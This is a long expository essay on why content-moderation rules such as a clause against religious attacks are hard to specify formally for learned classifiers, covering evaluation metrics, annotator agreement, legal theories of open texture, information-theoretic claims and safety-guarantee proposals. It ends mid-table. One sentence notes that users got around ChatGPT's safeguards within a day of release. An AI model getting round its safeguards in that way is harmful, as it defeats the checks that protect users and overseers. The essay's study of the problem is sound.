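# Why content-moderation policies and other fuzzy requirements are hard to specify formally for learned classifiers

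## What checking a classifier against a written policy requires

A content-moderation policy sets out, in ordinary language, what users of an online platform may not post and which exceptions it allows. An invented clause can serve as an example: *Do not attack people because of their religion, except when quoting an attack to condemn it.* Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a similar rule. It bans direct attacks on people over their religious affiliation, among other characteristics, but lets users repeat someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them "where the speaker's intention is clear".

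No large platform can have people read every post. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 1.14 billion posts from Bluesky alone between March and December 2025. So platforms pass much of the work to learned classifiers, and someone then has to check whether the classifiers follow the policy. Much of the difficulty comes before testing, when someone has to decide the right answer for each post.

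### From examples to decisions

A classifier of this kind is a function *f* that takes a post *x* and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Nobody writes the function by hand. Developers collect posts, have people attach an answer *y* to each one (1 for "violates", 0 for "does not violate"), and let a training procedure adjust the function's parameters *w* until the scores fit the answers as well as possible. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

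L(w) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

Here *m* is the number of examples, ℓ penalises the mismatch between score and answer on one example, and λR(w) is a penalty that favours simpler functions. The clause about religion does not appear in the formula, so the classifier can learn it only from the *y*'s. A language model that receives the policy text along with the post works differently, but testing it still requires the *y*'s.

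A classifier that outputs scores needs a threshold to turn them into decisions. Google's teaching material for developers gives the example of a spam filter that scores an email 0.75, meaning a 75% likelihood of spam. The developer has to choose the score above which mail goes to the spam folder. A moderation classifier likewise needs a number *t* such that it flags *x* whenever *f(x)* > *t*. Raising *t* tends to make the classifier wrongly flag fewer posts that comply with the policy, but miss more that violate it. The clause doesn't specify what *t* should be.

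### What a proof would need

In computer science, verification in the strict sense means proving that a system does what it should. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to a verifier: a model of the system (S), a model of the environment that supplies the system's inputs (E), and the property the system should have (Φ). The verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. Φ is the specification, and it must be precise enough to determine whether any given output is correct for its input.

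Sorting a list of numbers is easy to specify precisely. *Sort*, a set of exercises on Princeton's computer science site, gives the whole specification in one line, which requires that for every input list, the output is a sorted permutation of the input. Empty and one-element lists are defined as sorted, and a longer list is sorted if each element is no greater than the next. Given any pair of lists, a program can check whether the second is a correct output for the first. A student can also prove that a sorting program is correct for every list, including those never tested.

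For the clause, S is definite because the trained function is a fixed piece of arithmetic, however large. E is harder to define because someone has to decide what counts as an input. It could be the words alone, or the words with the image, the thread above them and the account's history. Two posts might consist of the same quoted insult against Sikhs, one replying to "What did that preacher say? I want to report him." and the other to "What do you think of your new neighbours?" The right decisions differ but the text is identical, so no function of the text alone can be right about both.

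We can write a specification Φ that resembles the one for sorting: for every post, the classifier flags it if and only if the post attacks people because of their religion and does not quote an attack to condemn it. But "attacks", "because of" and "to condemn" then need formal definitions, as "sorted" did, and each attempt to define them introduces more words that need defining. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same problem for the word "pedestrian".

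For self-driving cars, which raise the same problem, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the part that recognises objects. The car must keep a minimum distance from anything near it while it moves. This is sensible for a car because recognition serves a physical goal that engineers can measure. A moderation classifier has no such downstream goal. The policy is about the classifier's decision itself, so a specification of the whole system would still have to contain terms like "attack" and "condemn".

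*Sort* warns that nobody can prove that even a sorting specification is the right one, because the programmer starts with an informal idea of what they want. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. This can't yet be done for the policy clause, because nobody has even one formal statement of it.

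### Three gaps

Developers use data in place of Φ. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that the dataset must count as part of a learned system's specification, and should therefore be as complete and correct as any other part. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also treats the training data as an implicit specification, but notes that it isn't mathematically precise. Ten thousand labelled posts specify the right answer only for those posts, so they don't determine how a new post should be classified.

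Errors can enter at three points between what the clause's writers wanted and what the classifier does.

One gap is between a policy's intention and its text. Suppose a newspaper quotes a politician's attack on Hindus in a neutral report. The invented clause exempts quoting an attack *to condemn it*, so the neutral report violates the policy as written, though this is almost certainly unintended. A classifier that followed the clause perfectly would take down the newspaper's post. Meta's wording is broader, since it mentions reporting as well as condemning and makes room for satire elsewhere on the page.

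The reference labels can also differ from the policy text. A reference label is the answer that a test treats as correct for a given post, and it usually comes from people. Suppose someone quotes a vicious sentence about Muslims and adds only "Wow", which could express disgust or delight. One annotator marks the post as a violation, a second doesn't, and a third breaks the tie, but the dataset records only a 1 or a 0. Majumdar and colleagues labeled their Bluesky benchmark in about the same way, with two co-authors judging every post and a third resolving disagreements. Sometimes the policy itself doesn't settle the answer. Meta writes that where the speaker's intention is unclear, "we may remove content". This wording permits both outcomes, so the policy can't determine which label is correct for such a post.

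The last gap, between the labels and what the classifier does, is one that machine learning practitioners routinely work on. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the usual process, in which practitioners collect several people's answers for each item, merge them into one "ground truth" label, train the model on some of the items, and compare its predictions with the labels on held-out test items.

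Test-set accuracy measures only how closely a classifier's behaviour matches the annotators' labels. Suppose a hastily written guideline told annotators to pass anything inside quotation marks. They all follow it and agree perfectly, and the classifier learns the same rule and scores 100% on the test. It then passes a post that quotes a call to drive the Jews out of town and adds "finally someone says it". The post violates the written policy, but neither the annotator agreement nor the test accuracy reveals the error.

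Social scientists have dealt with the two earlier gaps for decades when measuring things like democracy or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow their framework for AI. They separate the background concept (everything people might mean by a term) from the systematized concept (one explicit definition, tied to things one can observe), and both of these from the instruments, such as annotation guidelines and classifiers, that produce the measurements. This lets people argue about the definition separately from the instrument. But the framework doesn't supply correct labels, and Wallach and colleagues note that abstract concepts have no universally agreed ones to check a measurement against. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same problem in software engineering, where developers turn requirements about the world into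 datasets and metrics, and each of these proxies rests on assumptions that may not hold.

### The measures, on one table

The figures that researchers report for classifiers all come from a table like this one, with invented counts for 1,000 posts:

| | Label: violates | Label: does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Classifier does not flag | 10 | 950 | 960 |
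| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all posts that violate the policy, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that violate it, here 20 of 40, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, here 20 of 30, or 0.67, and the miss rate is the remaining 0.33. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or 0.57. When precision and recall are very different, F1 stays close to the lower one. For instance, Majumdar and colleagues report that Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22 on a random sample of the platform's posts.

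Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the labels, is (20 + 950) / 1,000, or 97%. A classifier that never flags anything also scores 97%, because it gets the 970 harmless posts right. Google warns of the same problem with an example in which one class makes up 1% of the data and a useless model is 99% accurate.

Annotator agreement has the same weakness. Let the rows of the table belong to a second annotator in place of the classifier, and the columns to the first. The two agree on 97% of the posts. But two people who hardly ever say "violates" will agree most of the time whatever they read, and the usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

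κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept the same rate of "violates" answers but handed them out at random. One annotator says "violates" for 4% of the posts and the other for 3%, so pₑ = 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324. That makes κ = (0.97 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table shows why the figure drops so far: at least one of the two annotators objected to 50 posts, and they agreed on only 20 of those. Had both called half the posts violations, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94.

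A kappa means little without the prevalence of violations in the sample. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 between their two annotators, on a benchmark to which they deliberately added posts that Bluesky had already moderated and others like them. They labeled about 30% of the benchmark unsafe, averaged over its four equal parts. The kappa doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on the benchmark's random posts, where violations are rare.

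Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between a model and people, and a low value can have more than one explanation. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, found kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 when comparing the models' answers with the human annotators' majority label. The models may have misread the posts, or they and the annotators may have been judging different things. The annotators were separating reclaimed from derogatory use, while at least one of the models scores harassment and hate, and the paper describes this comparison as not like for like.

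All of these measures compare the classifier with the labels, so they can't show whether the labels match the policy. In the table, the classifier disagrees with the labels on 30 posts. Suppose the text of the policy did settle every post, and 20 of the labels were wrong. If all 20 were among the 30 disagreements, the classifier would be right on those 20 and would depart from the policy on only 10 posts. If none were, it would depart from the policy on 50. Since only 30 posts were labelled as violations, that range is too wide to be much use.

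### Where this leaves someone who wants to check

Four difficulties follow: ambiguous labels, changing guidelines, the cost of sampling, and the incompleteness of partial specifications.

Ambiguity in the labels limits how well any classifier can score, however good the model. Gordon and colleagues computed this limit for a well-known dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. They used a hypothetical oracle that always gives the majority's answer, which earns a perfect score on the usual test. They compared its answers with each annotator's own stable opinion, after filtering out an estimate of slips and changes of mind. Their measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The oracle scored 0.73, on a task where real models had reportedly scored 0.95. The drop might be smaller for the clause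 about religion, because toxicity is a looser question.

Guidelines also change after content has been labeled. The change log on Meta's page shows that an earlier version expressly prohibited claims that people with a protected characteristic, including religion, spread the coronavirus. The current version no longer names such claims. Another line of the policy may still cover them, but someone has to recheck every label that was based on the deleted line.

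Random sampling requires a lot of annotation because violations are rare. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of their 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, counting violations of any of the platform's rules, so every recall figure from the sample is based on 27 posts. To find 300 unsafe posts at that rate, annotators would have to read about 11,000 posts, or double that if each post needs two opinions. Only some of the 300 would be attacks on religion, and posts that quote an attack to condemn it would have to be found among the other 97%, because the policy allows them.

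An alternative to a full specification is a partial one, which defines correctness only for some inputs or some relations between inputs. Seshia and colleagues' survey of specifications for neural networks gives the general form ∀x, y: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), which means that whenever an input meets condition P, the output must meet condition Q. The survey also describes invariance, which requires the same output for two inputs that differ only in some irrelevant way. For the clause, a natural candidate is that swapping the name of one religion for another should leave the decision unchanged. This requirement is precise, and a program can check it without a definition of "attack". However, a classifier that flags every post or no posts would also pass.

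## Theoretical arguments that vague terms cannot be fully specified

Requiring the same decision whichever religion a post names leaves most of the clause unspecified. Computer scientists who prove programs correct have argued that nobody could write down the rest, however much time and skill they had. Philosophers of law and, more recently, a researcher using information theory have argued the same. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

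### The missing predicate

Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects in front of a car, but they never answer this for the module alone. They suspect that a specification may be impossible to write when the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Judging whether a stranger's "Wow" expresses disgust or delight comes close to such a task.

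Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki show where an attempt breaks down. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* they write, in first-order logic, a condition that would be enough to make an image *I* a picture of a pedestrian:

Ped(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the image shows an object with two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, suitably joined. But a computer that receives a grid of pixels can't evaluate the formula until someone defines Leg, Torso, Arm and Head, which are as hard to define as Pedestrian was. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Logic supplies "and", "not" and "there exists", but not the predicates that tie a formula to pixels.

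The clause about religion has the same trouble:

Violates(x) ≡ ∃ a ∈ x · Attack(a) ∧ BecauseOfReligion(a) ∧ ¬(Quoted(a) ∧ Condemns(x, a))

The structure is fine, including the exception. Quoted is the only one of the four predicates that a program could begin to check, by looking for quotation marks, but people often quote without them.

Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, built a logic for stating what a classifier should achieve on a dataset. A demand for high recall comes out roughly as

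Violates(x) ⊃ P_(0.95, 1] Flagged(x)

which means that, among the posts that violate the policy, the share that the classifier flags lies above 95%. Given a finite dataset, a program can check a formula of this kind in time proportional to the number of items. It does so by looking up Violates in the labels. Kawamoto concedes that in applications like image recognition some basic formulas, such as the one for "this image shows a panda", have no mathematical definition and need experiments. So the logic handles performance, robustness and fairness, and takes the disputed word as given.

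Ways around the grounding problem work better for perception in cars than for moderating posts. One is to write the specification in terms that both people and programs can apply. Salay and Czarnecki point to wire-frame models of the body, which express what people mean by "two legs and a torso" and which a program can match against pixels, although developers still train them partly from examples. For text, a program can check any statement about strings, such as "the post contains the word *Sikh*", but nobody has found a comparable representation that captures what people mean by an insult.

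Another option is to require more than necessary. Engineers can precisely specify the requirement "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" and meet it with laser and radar sensors, and it covers every pedestrian in that range. Salay and Czarnecki note that this is no longer enough when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person. The equivalent for the clause would be to flag every post that names a religion, which would catch all the attacks that name one, along with holiday greetings that do. A moderation policy exists to distinguish between such posts, so this approach is almost never enough.

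A formal specification may also be too long to write in practice. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats a formal specification as a program that takes any other program and returns whether it meets the specification. The complexity of a task is then the length of the shortest such program, and the paper reports a conjecture that many tasks need more than a million lines. For comparison, it cites the EU's AI Act, which is 144 pages long and still far from formal. This is only a conjecture, and a very long specification can still exist. A trained classifier is itself a long, precise function, so a platform could declare its classifier to be the specification. The classifier would then be right by definition on every post, so checking it against the specification could never reveal an error. Salay and Czarnecki rule this out by requiring that a specification have a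 formal meaning and that a human be able to grasp where its limits lie.

The argument from formal methods is that nobody has a readable specification that reduces "attack" to facts about strings. Attempts to write one have consistently ended in other, similarly vague words, though this doesn't prove that success is impossible.

Lacking a specification rules out many of the usual methods for checking software, but not all of them. Salay and Czarnecki examined the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, recommends for software, and weighted them by how strongly the standard recommends them. If engineers have no specification but can interpret the model, about half of the methods by weight remain usable (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). If they have a specification but cannot interpret the model, the figures are 0.26 for verification and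 0.97 for testing. A moderation classifier built on a neural network usually has neither a specification nor an interpretable model, and Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that combination.

### Using people's performance as the specification

If nobody can define the word, one could specify how well the classifier should do compared with people who understand it. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, develops this idea from a formula that the requirements engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997:

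D, S ⊢ R

*R* is the requirement, stated in terms of the world: take down attacks on people because of their religion. *S* specifies what the system does at its boundary with the world. *D* is the set of assumptions about the world under which *S* brings about *R*. The sign ⊢ means "entails". For a learned system, *D* must include the assumption that the training data are true and representative. A mathematician could prove that a program implements *S*, but no proof can establish the whole formula, because whether *D* holds is a matter of fact.

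Berry's example is a system that finds stop signs in images. He thinks "return only images that contain stop signs" is a good *R* but useless as an *S*, because nobody can act on it. He replaces it with measures, thresholds for them, and a description of how people will use the output. The thresholds can come from human experts, who classify a set of images, develop a "gold set" of right answers, and score their own recall and precision against it. Their average scores are the humanly achievable recall and precision, which the system should match or beat.

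The description of use matters because the same error rates can be acceptable for one use and not for another. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and the system returns 400 images, of which 190 really have one. Recall is 95% and precision is 47.5%. If people are going to check the output before using it as training data, the system is helpful because it leaves them 60% fewer images to look through. If the system is driving a car, more than half of its stops are for signs that don't exist, and other drivers may run into the back of it. A moderation classifier with these figures might likewise be acceptable for selecting posts for human review, but terrible for deleting posts automatically.

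This is probably the most usable answer from software engineering, but Berry acknowledges that whether a system meets such a specification is a matter of engineering judgement, with no clear yes-or-no answer. He also assumes that, without a complete specification, what people do in practice counts as correct.

For stop signs that premise is harmless. Berry guesses that people score about 99%, though he notes that someone should test this. For "attack" it causes a problem, because the people who make the gold set disagree about the word. Suppose the rows of the table in the previous section are a second annotator's labels, and the first annotator's labels are the gold set. The second annotator then has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.50. A classifier that only had to match the second annotator's scores could miss a third of the violations, and half of what it flagged could be innocent.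 Vaguer terms lower the human scores, which makes this specification easier to satisfy.

### Open texture

In his essay *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we would say of a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. We have no rule for such a case. He called this the open texture of ordinary words and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it inconsistently, and a stricter definition can fix that. "Gold" has a settled use, but no definition can rule out a future substance that passes every known test for gold and does something gold never does. Mathematical terms don't have this problem. Once we know a triangle's three sides, no later discovery can make us doubt that it is a triangle. "Sorted" was easy to specify for the same reason.

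H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra, where a judge has to choose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove the penumbra by drafting more carefully. They don't know all the combinations of facts that will arise. Their aims are also indeterminate, because until a case such as an electric toy car comes up, nobody has decided how much peace in the park to trade for children's fun.

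The newspaper that neutrally quotes an attack on Hindus is a case of indeterminate aims. The clause's imaginary drafters wanted to protect people from attacks and to let others condemn them. They hadn't weighed either aim against news reporting, so reading the clause more closely won't show what they intended for this case.

Engineers of self-driving cars have encountered the problem of unforeseeable facts. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* observes that designers must divide the world into conditions the car has to handle and conditions it doesn't, because otherwise they could not write a finite specification. It adds that every such division is wrong, because anything physically possible can happen, including a cyclist on the motorway.

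Lon Fuller objected to Hart in the same year, 1958, with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it's doubtful that the rule forbids it. If Fuller is right, even the core depends on the rule's purpose, and a formal definition of "vehicle" would give wrong results in some cases where everybody agrees that the word applies.

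Formalising the clause on religion produces failures of both kinds. Here is a version that a program could run today:

*Flag a post if one sentence contains a word from list A (names of religious groups) and a word from list B (insults and words for filth, crime or disease), unless that sentence is in quotation marks and the rest of the post contains a word from list C ("disgusting", "shameful" and so on).*

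It catches "Muslims on our street are sick of the filthy water coming out of the taps", which complains about the water and doesn't attack Muslims. It misses "Ever since that temple opened I keep my kids indoors. You know what those people are like", which contains no word from list A or list B.

A second version tries to capture meaning. Assume, generously, that some program can recognise each of the things it mentions:

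*Flag a post if it contains the claim that the members of a religious group are criminal, diseased, less than human or deserving of harm, unless the post attributes the claim to someone else and adds that it is wrong.*

This catches a survivor who writes "The militia told us that all Yazidis deserve to die. I still hear it at night", because she never says that the militia was wrong. It misses the joke "My uncle says Hindus are all thieves. He's wrong. Thieves at least work for it", which satisfies every condition of the exception. The policy could require that the poster *sincerely* reject the claim, but then someone would have to define sincerity.

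In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer gave a general reason to expect rules to misclassify some cases. A rule covers a class of cases because that class usually bears on the rule's purpose. For example, a restaurant might put up a "No dogs" sign so that guests aren't disturbed. The sign excludes a quiet, well-trained dog, so it covers too much, and it doesn't exclude a bear, so it covers too little. Any rule that people can apply without going back to its purpose is likely to have both problems. Schauer didn't think this was a reason to give up on rules, because following them even when they give a poor result makes decisions predictable and limits the discretion of whoever enforces them.

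Although rules normally cause errors in both directions, a rule can still be worth writing if it will be applied often. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the effort that rules and standards require. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers settle the content before people act. With a standard, such as "don't drive at an excessive speed", they leave the content to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule takes more effort to work out at the start, while a standard takes more effort each time it is applied. Suppose a platform spends 40 hours deciding how the clause treats neutral news quotations, and this cuts a moderator's time per post from five minutes to one. After 600 such posts, the time saved equals the 40 hours spent.

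Given these numbers, a large platform should settle a great deal in advance, but Kaplow's argument depends on how often *similar* cases recur. Neutral news quotations recur constantly, while the uncle joke may never recur in that form, so working out a rule for it would waste effort. On social media, unlike in the park example, people who want to attack a religious group can also read the rule and write something that falls just outside it. They can deliberately create the kind of unforeseen case that Waismann illustrated with his imaginary giant cat.

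A learned classifier is neither a rule nor a standard in Kaplow's sense. Annotators label posts one at a time, as judges apply a standard, and training then fixes how the classifier treats later posts, as a rule would. But nobody has written this rule down, so users can't consult it and policy staff can't see where it covers too much.

Open texture gives good reason to think that any definition of "attack" will leave some cases unsettled or badly settled, but it gives no estimate of how many. Hart thought that rules have plenty of plain cases, and a specification that handled 99% of posts correctly and passed the rest to a person would be useful. But someone would still need to state which posts belong to the 99%, and defining the plain cases requires the missing predicates as much as defining the hard ones does.

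### Young's theorem

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to go further and prove that no system can have a complete specification of harm when harm is defined outside the specification. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) restates this more briefly, using two quantities from information theory.

Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful, treated as a random variable. Its entropy, H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o), measures in bits how uncertain we are about *O* before learning anything. Let *S* be the specification (Young writes *I*, which is also the symbol for the next quantity). The mutual information

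I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know *S*. H(O | S) is what remains. Young's claim is that for any external concept with some ambiguity or dependence on context, a condition written as H(O) > 0,

I(O; S) < H(O)

whatever the algorithm and however much data it has. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is.

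We can compute these quantities for the table in the previous section by treating its labels as the truth and the classifier's decisions as *S*. With 3% of posts in violation, H(O) is about 0.194 bits. After we see the classifier's decision, about 0.120 bits of uncertainty remain on average, so the mutual information is 0.074 bits and the ratio is 0.38.

The ratio is an odd measure of safety because reversing every decision doesn't change it. If the classifier flagged exactly the posts that it used to leave alone, anyone who knew this could recover the old decisions, so the ratio would still be 0.38. For the same reason, a classifier that was wrong about every post would get the maximum score of 1.

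A more serious problem is that the theorem's strict inequality, I(O; S) < H(O), doesn't follow from H(O) > 0. If *O* is the result of a fair coin toss and *S* is a written record of it, H(O) and I(O; S) are both 1 bit. Young derives the strict inequality from the externality of *O* and the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal can't add information about its source. But the data processing inequality only yields "less than or equal to". By the definition of mutual information, the strict inequality holds exactly when H(O | S) > 0, which means the specification leaves some uncertainty about *O*.

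The theorem depends on what "external" means. If it means that no specification can settle the concept, the theorem assumes its conclusion. If it only means that someone other than the system's designer decides what counts, the theorem is false. For example, a legislature sets the speed limit without consulting the makers of car software, but the software can still store the number 55 exactly.

A weaker version does hold, and it's worth having. Let *X* be everything the classifier receives about a post. A specification that works only from *X* can carry no more information about the truth than *X* does:

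I(O; S) ≤ I(O; X) = H(O) − H(O | X)

If H(O | X) > 0, meaning that the whole input doesn't determine the right answer, then no specification over those inputs can be complete. In the previous section's example of the quoted insult against Sikhs, identical words called for different decisions depending on the message they replied to. Including the thread in *X* resolves that case. More context won't help when people who know all of it still disagree about a post. If the right answer is defined as what a randomly chosen person would say, a post that divides people evenly leaves one bit of uncertainty.

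Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm through large studies of annotator disagreement. Such studies would be useful, but disagreement about the same item measures H(O | X), the quantity in the weaker version, rather than H(O). H(O) is above zero even for a concept nobody disputes, as long as some items fall under it and others don't.

A platform can avoid this indeterminacy by stipulating what its own rule means. If Meta announced tomorrow that neutral news reports never count as attacks, then under its policy they wouldn't. With enough stipulations like this, a platform could in principle reduce H(O | X) to zero. The word-list version of the clause does so, since it is complete and precise, but it flags a complaint about tap water. The classifier can then match the rule, but the rule fails to match its purpose, which is the problem Schauer had already identified.

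A platform can also define an attack as whatever its review panel decides is one. The panel can then rule on every case that reaches it, but nobody can write down all its rulings in advance, and the standard is still external to the classifier.

Another of Young's results concerns ambiguous terms that have two possible meanings each, with constraints on how the meanings fit together. Deciding whether any consistent interpretation exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. But a policy with 20 such terms has only about a million interpretations (2²⁰), which a laptop can check. A consistent reading of "attack" and "condemn" also may not be the one the writers meant. Other hardness results are similarly limited in relevance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several, including the result that verifying even simple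 properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, but these concern verifying a property after someone has stated it. The paper's remark that written principles shift the problem to the specification itself is more relevant here.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, so a difference between the specified goal and the intended one doesn't by itself mean the specification has an important defect. For example, little would be lost if the clause failed to cover insults in Latin verse, because they are rare.

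A more useful theorem would establish how much a specification needs to contain for a given level of performance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives such a result, a lower bound on the mutual information between the true reward and the specified one. The bound assumes, among other things, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails for posts, because two nearly identical insults almost always deserve the same decision. Classifiers can learn from examples only because of this regularity.

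### Guarantees without a complete definition

Some researchers accept that harm is very hard to define but still want mathematical guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that testing alone can't give high confidence because testers may miss serious faults. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

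Dalrymple and colleagues write that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general. Where no single definition is adequate, they would allow several at once, or a probability distribution over candidates. They would also accept guarantees weaker than proof, down to an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) starts from the concern that a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. It proposes a cautious guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold under any plausible reading of the safety specification.

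The two ideas can lead to different decisions under the clause. Suppose a platform has three candidate definitions of "attack". The narrowest covers insults and threats, a wider one adds demeaning generalisations, and the widest also adds mockery of religious practices. The platform gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order. Someone posts a joke about fasting that violates only the widest definition. Averaging over the definitions gives a 20% probability that the post violates the rule, so the platform might leave it up. The cautious guardrail checks each plausible definition separately and blocks the post because a violation is nearly certain under one of them.

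Neither method supplies the missing predicate. A program must be able to evaluate each candidate definition, so there are now three definitions of "attack" to write instead of one, and all three may miss the post about the temple. The weights also need a source. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria, which is reasonable, but people who deliberate about religious insults may well end up with another disputed policy.

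Caution also works less well for a moderator than for an agent. An agent stopped by a guardrail does nothing, which is often safe. A moderator has no neutral option, because the clause is meant to prevent both wrongful removals and wrongful approvals. Blocking every post that might be an attack silences the survivor who quotes the militia, and leaving up every post that might be permitted keeps the uncle joke online.

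Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification derives its guarantees by deduction from fully specified rules and symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the state of the real world accurately enough to prove much about what an AI system will do in it. This is a serious objection to proving that a system will never harm anyone. It is a weaker objection to proving narrower properties, such as the minimum distance that Seshia and colleagues want a moving car to keep, or the setting-specific definitions of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues mention as an alternative to a general one.

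Most of Dickson's objection does not apply to a moderation classifier. A post is a file and the trained function is fixed arithmetic, so nobody has to model any chemistry, and researchers have proved some properties of real networks. The difficulty is in finding narrow properties that together capture what the clause means. Requiring a car to keep its distance covers much of what people fear from it. A platform could require that changing capital letters to lowercase never alters a decision, and that the classifier flags any exact copy of a post that moderators have already removed. But a classifier could provably meet both requirements and still take down the survivor's post about the militia.

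## Experiments in which people write a rule or apply one

Annotators may be able to apply the clause without a definition of "attack" that a program could run. If they mostly agreed, their labels could substitute for the missing specification. Researchers have tested this by giving many people the same posts and varying the written rule or question that comes with them.

### Whether a definition helps

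Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about the refugee crisis and discarded those that were hard to understand. In an online survey, 56 people each judged 20 of the tweets. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

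The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that uses the same scale and works for any number of annotators. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. The researchers knew the definitions in the literature, but they also fell short, with an alpha of 0.38 when pairs of them labelled the full collection of 541 tweets.

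The definition did affect what people wanted to ban. Without it, participants called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban 17.6%. With it, both figures were 32.6%, and people answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. With the definition, people seem to have accepted that hate speech should be banned, but they didn't agree any more on which tweets were hate speech.

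The percentage of each group that called a tweet hate speech was far more repeatable than any one person's answer. Ross and colleagues found a correlation of 0.895 between the two groups' percentages across 20 tweets. That is a small sample, though, and Twitter's rule was only two sentences long and didn't explain the word "attack".

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, also tried a much longer text. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets.

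| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a one-sentence definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

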